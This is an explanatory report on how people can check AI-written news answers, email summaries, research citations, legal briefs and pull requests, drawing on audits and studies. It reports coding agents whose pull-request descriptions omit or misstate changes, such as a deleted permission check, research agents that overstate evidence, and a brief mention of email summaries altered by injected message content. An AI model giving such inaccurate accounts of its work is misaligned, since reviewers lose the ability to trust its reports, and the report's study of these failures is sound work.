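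The journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that every broadcaster asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

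| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants, including Gemini, had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, so a test of accuracy alone would not have shown how Gemini differed from the others. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

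The EBU announced the results under the headline *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) and gave the share as 45%. This overstates misrepresentation because the sourcing category includes answers that provide no sources, so an entirely accurate answer could count toward the 45%. The 20% with significant accuracy issues is a better guide to how often the assistants got the news badly wrong. Broadcasters also have a stake in the findings because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Each journalist judged what counted as "significant", although the report supports these judgments with many examples that are hard to dispute.

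In late May 2025, Copilot gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS an answer that named Francis as the current pope and also reported his death on 21 April. Gemini gave the BBC an answer stating that a change in the law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned only selling and supplying them.

Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham included invented quotes from the workers' union and the city council. It also changed a real quote from the union's leader, who had said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", still in quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. A reader can catch these errors quickly by searching the linked article for the quoted words, if the link leads to the right article.

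The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The share with accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy and sourcing again changed separately for Gemini, whose accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25% while its sourcing issues stayed at about 47%.

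The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the paid versions were better, the real improvement between rounds was larger than the measured improvement.

In October 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October figures. The article also reports that 10% of people use AI chatbots for news, up from 7% in the previous year's survey.

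Newer tests of how AI systems handle false stories found mixed accuracy, but they weren't designed to measure whether linked sources supported the answers. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Some repeated the misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles correcting it.

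### Longer reports from research agents

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web in many steps and then writes a long report with citations. Its users hand over most of their reading to it, so they depend heavily on its citations. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search tools and research agents. Some were debate questions, and others came from specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

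The paper puts the agents' citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. The low end is uncertain because the paper gives Gemini's agent 50.3% in its results table but 40.3% in its text. OpenAI's agent, GPT-5 Deep Research, had the highest accuracy, at 79%. It also had by far the lowest share of unsupported statements, at 12.5%, compared with 54% for Gemini's agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

GPT-5 Deep Research wrote 142 statements per answer on average, of which about 124 addressed the question. Around 15 of those 124 (12.5%) had no support in any of the listed sources. The agent also included about 200 citations per report. Roughly 40 of them pointed to a page that didn't contain the statement, and few readers would open all 200 links to find them.

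The measurements are rough. An AI judge made about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supported a statement. When people repeated 100 of them, their verdicts correlated only moderately with the AI's (0.62). Small differences between agents therefore mean little, but the gap between 12.5% and 97.5% is much harder to attribute to the judge's errors.

These results are from 2025, and AI companies replace their models quickly, but older figures give some idea of the trend. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews a 2023 audit of four AI search tools, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, in which 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Two years later, GPT-5 Deep Research scored only slightly higher, and most of the other systems scored lower. This suggests that citations were not improving as fast as the models' other abilities, although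 the studies used different questions and methods, so the comparison doesn't show that citations got worse.

### When an AI wrote the source as well

Audits of whether linked pages support AI answers assume that the pages are worth checking against. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined whether AI had written the pages themselves. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. All four systems cited such pages, and the share was highest for questions about the environment.

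Martinez reports that 19,154 pages were classified and that 27% of the cited addresses were missing from the analysis because the page was inaccessible, removed or not text. If none of the missing pages were AI-written, the AI-written share of all cited addresses would be about 12%. Pangram can also mislabel pages, but wrongly flagging 1% of human-written pages would account for less than one of the 16 percentage points.

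Allaham and Diakopoulos are concerned that language models make mistakes and that AI-written pages may be of lower quality on average, though they acknowledge that such pages are not necessarily wrong. They point to research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block the programs that AI companies use to collect text. Companies also publish AI-written lists of the "best" products that put their own first, hoping that AI search tools will pick up the lists.

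A support audit can't detect any of this. If an AI-written page contains a false claim and an AI answer repeats it, the auditor marks the claim as supported. A reader who opens the link and finds the claim is similarly reassured, but has only compared one AI system's account with another's. If similar models wrote both accounts, their agreement is weak evidence that the claim is true.

The raw evidence about a medical trial is the trial's own report or data. An AI-written article about the trial is at least one link away from that evidence, and may not link to it at all. But an AI-written page can also be an original source. A company's refund policy, for example, is the original source for what the company promises its customers, even if AI wrote it.

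Second-hand accounts written by people can also fail to lead readers to the original source. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, one claim in the answer came from a Wikipedia page, which Gemini named but didn't link to. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a Le Monde article behind a paywall, so a reader could trace the claim that far and still not see the original. AI-written pages may be even harder to trace, because they may name no source and have no author to ask.

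## Email: reading summaries instead of messages

Few people can compare an email with its AI summary, whereas anyone can compare an AI answer about the news with the published article. The sender never sees the summary, the recipient may read only the summary, and outside auditors normally see neither the message nor the summary. The public evidence on AI in email is therefore mostly incidents and product documents, which reveal little about how often errors occur.

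### What Gmail and Apple Mail show

Gmail, which has about 3 billion users, shows an AI Overview of the main points and replies at the top of long threads. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced the feature in January 2026, free for US users. It has since become available worldwide in eight languages, according to Digital Matters' *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026). On 10 November, Google (2026) began extending it to all adults with work or school accounts.

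Gmail also answers questions about the inbox, such as when a flight leaves. It finds the emails that look most relevant and writes an answer from them. A separate view called AI Inbox lists suggested to-dos and "topics to catch up on". Apple Mail puts summaries in the ordinary message list, where a short summary replaces the first lines of each unread email. It can also move messages it classes as urgent to the top.

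| Feature | On by default? | Who has it | How to reach the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail thread summaries | Yes, if Gmail's "smart features" are on | Adults with personal, work or school accounts | Scroll down to the messages |
| Gmail answers about the inbox | Yes, if smart features are on and the user asks a question | US users in English, in a gradual rollout | Open the search results below the answer |
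| Gmail AI Inbox | Yes, as a separate view that users can hide | Paying personal and work users, US and English only | Follow the link beside an item, or use the ordinary inbox |
| Apple Mail previews | Yes, once Apple Intelligence is on | Users of devices that support Apple Intelligence | Open the message, or bring back the first lines in settings |

Gmail's smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, according to Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*. Elsewhere, users can avoid thread summaries by turning smart features off, but they also lose tools such as AI proofreading. Apple has a separate setting for its previews. Employers can disable Gemini features in Gmail, though Digital Matters' *Gmail AI Inbox and Gmail Live Reach Workspace* (2026) reports that they have no control over AI Inbox.

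The original message is never more than a click or two away, so access is much less of a problem than with a paywalled article or a deleted log. But AI summaries give people less reason to open it. Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* advertises that an answer "eliminates the need to review individual messages". In Apple Mail, summaries also replace the line or two of the sender's own words that people used to see when scanning the inbox, which removes a small check they made without trying.

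### One thread, summarized

Suppose Nora, who runs a choir, is booking a hall for a concert. The thread has four messages:

- On Monday, Nora asks whether the hall is free on 13 June.
- On Tuesday, Sam, the hall's manager, agrees to that date for £1,800, provided that Nora sends proof of insurance by Friday.
- On Wednesday, an impostor using Sam's name asks for a £500 deposit to a new bank account. The address differs from Sam's by one letter.
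- On Thursday, Sam's colleague Ana writes that the hall will be closed for repairs on 13 June, and offers 20 June instead.

The summary above the thread reads, "Sam agreed to 13 June for £1,800 and asked for a £500 deposit by bank transfer." This example is invented, and a good summarizer would do better, but each of its faults is easy to imagine in a summary this short.

The summary omits the insurance condition, so Nora may miss Friday's deadline without knowing that she had one. It also omits the sender's exact address, which was the best sign that the third message was a fraud, and it presents the impostor's request as Sam's.

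Ana's message is the most awkward omission, because without it a true statement becomes misleading. Sam did agree to 13 June, and a link to Tuesday's message would support that claim. A reader therefore has to continue to the end of the thread to find the problem.

Nora might well do so. Gmail normally opens a thread at its latest message, so she would see Ana's email when she looked below the summary, though she might have to expand Tuesday's message to find the condition. She is more likely to miss the condition if she reads only a preview or an item in AI Inbox, because neither shows the rest of the thread.

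### Messages that never appear

Nora's insurer has also emailed her to say that her policy runs out on 31 May. Gmail filed the email under Promotions, among the insurer's advertisements. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* explains that the view takes information only from the Primary tab, leaves out anything the user has archived, muted or snoozed, and doesn't support attachments or encrypted emails. The expiry date therefore won't appear among Nora's to-dos, and neither will a condition that appears only in an attached contract.

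AI Inbox has to pick out the important messages from those it covers. Google's January announcement lists some of the signals AI Inbox uses to identify important people: whom the user emails often, who is in the user's contacts, and what relationships the messages suggest. These signals make sense for a colleague or a sister, but they are probably weaker for a first email from a court or a new doctor, which can be the most important message of the week.

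A reader can find what a thread summary left out by reading the thread, but if a ranking leaves out a whole message, the reader doesn't know which thread to open. Suppose 300 emails arrive in a week, AI Inbox draws on 30 of them, and two of the other 270 are important. Checking all 30 against the originals would not reveal the missing two. If the reader also opened 20 of those 270 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two would be about 14%. To be certain of finding both, the reader would have to look through all 270, which is the work AI Inbox was supposed to save.

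Google is also unlikely to hear about such mistakes. Users can rate a to-do or topic as good or bad, but a message that never appeared has no rating button. The "Mark all as read" button also marks the emails behind the listed topics as read in the ordinary inbox. A user who presses it after reading the summaries can no longer tell from the bold type which of those emails they never opened.

Sorting mail is not new, and most people like it. A reviewer for Android Authority listed AI Inbox's exclusion of Promotions and Social mail among its best qualities. Someone who skims an inbox by hand also ranks messages, often badly, but at least sees every sender and subject line and may stop at the insurer's name.

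### Apple's false news alerts

The best-known errors in AI summaries on phones were in news alerts, not email. Apple's notification summaries, which condense incoming alerts on the lock screen, falsely told some iPhone users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert carried the BBC's logo, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Another alert said Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet taken place. The same feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024).

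After the BBC complained, Apple suspended notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. In the same update, iOS 18.3, Apple put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning that they could contain errors (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025).

News summaries returned with iOS 26 later that year. Users who turn them on see a red warning, and each summary is labeled as written by Apple Intelligence. The warning advises people to "Verify Information" (SlashGear, *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*), but it can't show them which summaries need checking.

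The summaries may have improved as well. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to find about one wrong summary a week across all apps, and could not recall finding any in the new version. This is one person's memory, and it covers only the errors they noticed.

The BBC could catch the false alerts because it had written the headlines and many people received the alerts. No comparable organization checks summaries of private mail. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* notes that the suspension did not cover personal and professional messages.

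Errors in email summaries become public when a recipient compares the summary with the original and posts the result. *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025), a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, describes three errors found within a few days. One summary turned an order of $4.27 into one of $427. Another counted the total on a receipt for two bike rides as a third ride, then got the new sum wrong. The third capitalized "new balance" on a medical bill, as if the bill came from the shoe company. All three looked odd enough to make a reader open the email. The blogger might never have checked a more plausible error, such as $47.20 instead of $42.70.

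### Scam messages marked as priority

Apple's software has also made scam messages more prominent. In Crikey's *Apple’s new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025), an Australian user describes a fake email about his taxes that his iPhone summarized and marked as a priority. The summary was a calm sentence about income tax of 751.23 Australian dollars "pending preparation for Lodgement". Apple did not answer Crikey's request for comment.

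heise's *New AI sorting* describes a similar case from Switzerland, involving an alleged refund of 376 francs. Apple Mail sorted the message into its most important category, and Apple Intelligence, which works separately, gave it priority too. The email named no company, pressed the reader to act at once and linked to an address that didn't match its contents.

Scammers, banks and tax offices all write about money and deadlines, so a system that looks for urgency will find it in messages from all of them. Summarizing then removes the clumsy wording and strange links that might have warned the reader. Daswin De Silva, an AI professor at La Trobe University, told Crikey that real and fake messages end up looking the same, so people have to go back and read the originals.

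These cases don't show that AI summaries cause more people to lose money. The scam emails had already passed the spam filter and would have reached the inbox without a summary. The people who reported them had recognized them as scams, and anyone who was fooled would be less likely to post a screenshot.

Outsiders have also been able to alter email summaries through the content of the messages they send. Google responded in 2025 that it was strengthening its defenses and had seen no real attacks of this kind.

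### When the assistant also replies

A wrong summary does no harm until somebody acts on it, and Nora has until then to open the thread. Gmail shortens that time by offering replies she can send with one click. If she accepts the suggestion "Great, see you on the 13th!", she sends the mistake to Sam under her own name. Sam may take the reply as a refusal of the new date, or as a promise to meet his condition.

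Sam may be reading summaries too. ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features* raises the prospect of AI systems reading and answering each other's messages while people glance at them. Two people could then agree in writing to terms neither had read. If they later disagreed, each would go back to the thread and find conditions they had never seen.

People seem willing to use AI drafts. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) cites internal Google data showing that 70% of business customers' employees who used the "Help Me Write" tool in Gmail or Google Docs took its suggestion. The figure doesn't show how many of them read the draft carefully or went back to the message they were answering.

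If an assistant sends mail or makes payments without asking, Nora would need a record of what it did as well as the original messages. A thread about a hall won't necessarily show that the assistant has transferred £500.

### What one would have to measure

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, measured errors in the Apple model that writes summaries on people's devices. The researchers reached the model through Apple's tools for app developers. They wrote more than 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs, each with a pronoun that could refer to either person. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity, but the model assigned the pronoun to one person in 77% of cases. About two-thirds of those choices, or roughly half of all cases, followed gender stereotypes, such as making the surgeon "he".

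In another 900 texts, which concerned traits such as religion or disability, the model made an unfounded connection 15% of the time. One text mentioned two clients, one of whom had tested positive, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client without support from the text. A Google model a third of the size made such connections in only 6% of cases, so the small size of Apple's model does not by itself explain its rate.

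These figures are not error rates for email, because the researchers deliberately made the texts ambiguous, and most real messages make it clear who did what. But the fault would matter in a thread where two colleagues discuss which of them will pay an invoice.

To measure an error rate, researchers would need real threads from volunteers. Someone would read each thread in full and list what a reply depends on, such as amounts, conditions and the latest decision, before seeing the summary, because a person who reads the summary first may miss what it omits. To test AI Inbox, researchers would ask recipients to review a sample of the messages it did not show and mark those they would have wanted to see.

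Testing whether summaries leave people worse informed would take an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's, with summaries hidden from a random half of participants. The researchers could count opened messages, missed deadlines and replies that needed correcting, and could send harmless imitation scams to see who responds. Google and Apple could do this far more easily than outsiders, who would need access to people's private mail.

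Email summaries should be compared with how people normally handle their email, and people seldom read all of it. If Nora used to miss four deadlines out of ten and now misses two, she is better off, even if she would have caught one of those two by skimming the inbox herself. A summary may also lead her to open a message she would otherwise have left unread. Counting only the errors in the summaries would miss these benefits.

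## Research papers and court filings: sources cited but not read

Reference lists and most court filings are public, so anyone can look up the sources they cite. Scientists and lawyers are expected to have read the sources they cite, and a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for every court decision in it. AI tools make it easier to cite a source without opening it.

### Invalid references in published papers

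In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, covering 2020 to 2025. Their software looked for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and flagged 2,530 citations without a close match. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. Most were real papers or non-academic sources such as websites, but 739 were invalid. They could not trace 603 of those, and the other 136 had wrong details, such as an incorrect title.

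The invalid citations came from 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. That increase amounts to about 105 of the 14,607 papers from 2025. AI-written references are a likely cause, but the counts don't prove it, and people made such errors before chatbots. Sixteen papers cite a method called AugMix under the same wrong title, which probably came from the "cite" button on a website.

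The true number of invalid citations could be much higher. The researchers also checked 400 of the citations that the software had passed and found no errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million citations. The software also compared only titles, so a citation of a real paper counts as valid even if the paper doesn't contain the claim it is cited for.

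Invented references are far more common in language models' answers than in published papers. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references on an exam for orthopaedic trainees, including some given with correct answers. Authors therefore seem to discard most invented references, or seldom ask models for references in this way.

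### What authors and reviewers check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about their habits. They kept 94 responses, though some questions applied to fewer people.

| Reported behaviour | Number | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Had copied a reference entry from the internet without checking it | 39 of 94 (41.5%) | 26 rarely, 13 often |
| Had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading the full text | 13 of 75 AI users (17.3%) | 8 once or twice, 5 often |
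| Did not check references thoroughly as a reviewer | 23 of 30 (76.7%) | 18 skimmed them, 5 did not check |

Some of these figures are less serious than they look, because someone can copy a reference entry and still have read the paper, and the second row includes people who read the abstract. The samples are also small. The 30 reviewers were volunteers who responded to emails and social media posts, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 59% to 88%.

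In response to another question, 38 of 84 authors said they would cite a paper from its abstract or title, at least if necessary, when they couldn't get the full text. People may under-report such habits. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that 80% of authors had not read the full text of the papers they cited.

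Reviewers are supposed to provide an independent check, but they have little time for it. In October 2026, Fang and colleagues reported interviews with 12 reviewers and a survey of 203. Of those surveyed, 178 named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations, 128 had trouble finding the exact statement in the cited source, and 82 had problems with restricted access to papers. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than most.

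One interviewee thought that only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might really matter. In the survey, reviewers reported checking citations for methods and comparisons more than those for background. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an error in a background citation can go unnoticed through many reviews. Of the six sets of conference reviewer guidelines the researchers examined, only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and it didn't specify which.

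People who use AI to prepare evidence face similar problems. Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026), in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, interviewed 13 people in Switzerland, including drug researchers, animal welfare officers and regulators. Four found AI summaries hard to check because the claims had no links to the passages behind them. Another stopped using AI to find papers after it had invented too many. A regulator said AI could write a database query in minutes or even seconds, which left reading the results as the slowest part of the job, and so the part where a shortcut would save the most time.

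### Summaries that overstate findings

A citation to a real paper can mislead by leaving out a limit on the paper's finding. In 1980, a short letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Authors have since cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. According to research that Fang and colleagues cite, fewer than 20% of the citations up to 2017 mentioned that the letter covered only hospital settings.

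AI summaries drop limits of this kind too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

- from a statement about a particular group to one about a whole category
- from the past tense to the present
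- from a finding to a recommendation

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion by these criteria. A simple request for a summary raised the number to 89 for LLaMA 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But a rise from 20 to 40 is not very reassuring, and might have been significant in a larger sample. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

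Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds differ from probability. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice the share.

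The test also counts changes in grammar whether or not the evidence justifies them. Changing "was frequent" to "is common", for example, may not mislead anyone. The results therefore show that the models broadened many claims, but not how many of the broader claims were false.

Newer systems still overstate what they cite, although the evidence comes from a different task. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, collected research reports from seven systems on four sets of questions. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contradictions. An AI judge then scored the claim from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that the claim was materially stronger than the evidence. These are the results for the five commercial systems on the largest question set.

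| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

On every question set, each system materially overstated at least 22% of its claims. But the judge may be too strict, since a person who rescored a sample of claims agreed with only 62% of its verdicts of material overstatement. The reports also draw on many documents, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of single texts, so we can't tell from the two studies whether models have improved since 2025.

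The systems probably overstated claims partly because they seldom opened their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which could easily leave out a study's limits. The researchers then gave both models the full texts and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Together, these two steps reduced the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5, more than either step did alone.

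Access to the evidence does not always prevent overstatement. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 was asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. It acknowledged the lack of randomized trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". Models seem to do better on narrower tasks. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports that models rarely invented information when they answered set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Omissions were more common, though most were differences of emphasis. The researchers could see them because experts had answered the same questions.

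### Fabricated authorities in court

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,200 incidents involving AI hallucinations in legal work, though the database can include only incidents that somebody noticed.

In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer filed an appeal brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions were fake. Most of the decisions existed but did not contain the quoted words. Many did not discuss the point they were supposed to support, and a few did not exist. The lawyer had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He then filed it without reading the final text.

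The Court of Appeal found the problem itself by comparing the brief with the decisions it cited. It ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000. It declined to award the other side its legal fees, because that side's lawyers had not reported the fake quotations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court.

Using one AI tool to check another was a weak safeguard. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and on average the models classified only 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing. A newer tool with access to a legal database would probably do much better at checking whether a decision exists, but a lawyer could also look up the decision directly.

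Courts have responded mainly by telling people to check their filings. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a model rule that individual judges can apply. It requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document, including people without a lawyer, to review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases. By signing, they certify that they have done so.

A similar instruction failed in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations despite his or her firm's written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. Williams argues that such policies are inadequate because they don't specify how much checking a particular tool and task require. That is a real difficulty when a tool subtly misinterprets a decision, but a poor excuse for citing a decision that doesn't exist, since one search would reveal the error.

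### Finding what is missing

A brief can pass all these checks and still omit the most important decision. For example, a tenant's lawyer might accurately cite six real decisions but leave out a seventh, in which a higher court rejected the same argument last year. Williams reports that a New York judge has identified this failure to address binding decisions as a major problem with AI-generated filings. American professional rules require lawyers to disclose such decisions even when they hurt the client, but only if the lawyer knows about them.

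Williams argues that reviewing the brief can't reveal such an omission, even in principle, because nothing in the text points to the missing decision. On this view, finding it requires redoing the work the tool was meant to save.

That is true of a reviewer who has only the brief, but an experienced housing lawyer may notice at once that last year's ruling is missing. Reviewers of research papers rely on the same kind of knowledge. When Xu and colleagues asked reviewers what they looked for in a reference list, the most common answer was missing related work. This check takes almost no effort, but it fails when reviewers work outside their own field, as they often do.

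Omissions from within a cited document are also easier to find than missing documents. A manager who has the 40-page catering audit can find the condition on page 31 by reading the whole audit. The second agent used by Singha Roy and colleagues similarly searches the cited documents for limits that a claim leaves out. Sonnet 5 gained 12 points on a scoring guide written by experts when it revised its reports using the evidence from both agents, compared with 9.7 points when it received the full documents. The evidence was about a fifth as long as the full documents, although the agents had to search all of them first. The agents would not have found a relevant paper that the report didn't cite.

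Someone has to look beyond the brief to find a missing source. But a second search can take less time than redoing all the work, because the lawyer has to read only what it adds. If an AI tool finds 12 relevant decisions and a librarian, working separately, finds 10, with eight on both lists, the lawyer has two new decisions to read.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many decisions both searches missed. The tool found eight of the librarian's 10 decisions, so it appears to find about 80% of the relevant ones. It found 12 in all, which suggests a total of 15 (12 ÷ 0.8). The two lists contain 14 between them, so about one is probably still missing.

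This estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both use the same database or similar AI models, they will tend to miss the same decisions, and a large overlap will be falsely reassuring. New York City's bar association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research. One of the people Vasu and colleagues interviewed never relies on a single AI tool, for fear of missing relevant studies.

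The opposing party has a strong motive to find a decision that hurts the other side, and its research costs the court nothing. But the opposing lawyers in *Noland* apparently missed 21 fake quotations, which are easier to find than an omitted decision. No opposing party checks legal advice that never reaches a court. Many people also have no lawyer to do this research. Williams notes that low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

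Sampling works well when the set of documents is fixed. If software sorts a company's emails by relevance to a lawsuit, lawyers can read a random sample of the rejected emails to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Williams argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated brief, because it is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a known set.

This is right for a single brief, but a firm that files 400 briefs a year could have someone redo the research for 20 chosen at random. If the tool misses a binding decision in 10% of briefs, and the new research always finds it, the chance of catching at least one omission is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the tool misses one in only 1% of briefs, the chance falls to 18%. The other 380 briefs would go out unchecked, so sampling would help the firm decide how far to trust the tool but would do little for a client whose case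 depended on a missing decision.

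## Code review: approving changes that AI wrote and described

Programmers have long checked one another's work before it goes live. Unlike a lawyer's brief, a code change comes with its raw evidence. The programmer edits a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which contains a description of the change and a diff showing the lines added and removed. Automated tests run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A reviewer reads the change and comments on particular lines, and the programmer revises it. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the shared code.

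A coding agent can now write the code, the description and the tests for a change, and another AI system can write the review. The person who asked for the change may have watched the agent work, but other reviewers usually have only the pull request. A reviewer who reads the description and skips the diff is judging the change by the agent's account of it.

Suppose a charity's website lets donors change the email address on their account. An AI agent opens a pull request with the description "Adds input validation to the email form. All tests pass." In the diff, a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign marks a new one:

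```diff
  def change_email(user, account, new_email):
-     if user.id != account.owner_id:
-         raise PermissionError
+     if "@" not in new_email:
+         raise ValueError("Not an email address")
      account.email = new_email
```

The two new lines reject text that can't be an email address, which is the validation mentioned in the description. The two deleted lines prevented donors from changing anyone else's address. Without them, anyone with an account can put their own email address on somebody else's account and then request a new password for it.

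Everything in the description is true. The agent's tests pass because they try only one valid address and one invalid one, and both times they log in as the account's owner. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. An older test in which someone other than the owner tries to change the address would fail, but only if somebody had written one and the agent had not deleted it.

A reviewer would probably notice the missing check in a six-line diff. The same two deletions are much easier to miss among 900 changed lines in 30 files, and reviewers now have many more AI-written changes to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to about 90% in April 2026.

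### When the description doesn't match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 public pull requests by five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. The researchers used software to score each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. For example, a description that mentioned new tests lost points if no test file had changed. The software flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%.

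The true rate is probably higher. In a sample of 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the software found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of those it flagged were real. If those rates held for the whole set, about 550 descriptions (2.4%) would be clearly wrong.

The method is better at finding careless descriptions than dangerous ones, so even the corrected figure provides little information about cases like the charity's. The software would probably pass the charity's description because it is about the right length, mentions no missing files and fits the task.

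The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the code. The most common fault, found in 45% of them, was describing changes that the code didn't contain. Another 22% left out significant changes, as in the charity example, and 19% were placeholders or boilerplate. To catch the obvious cases, the researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

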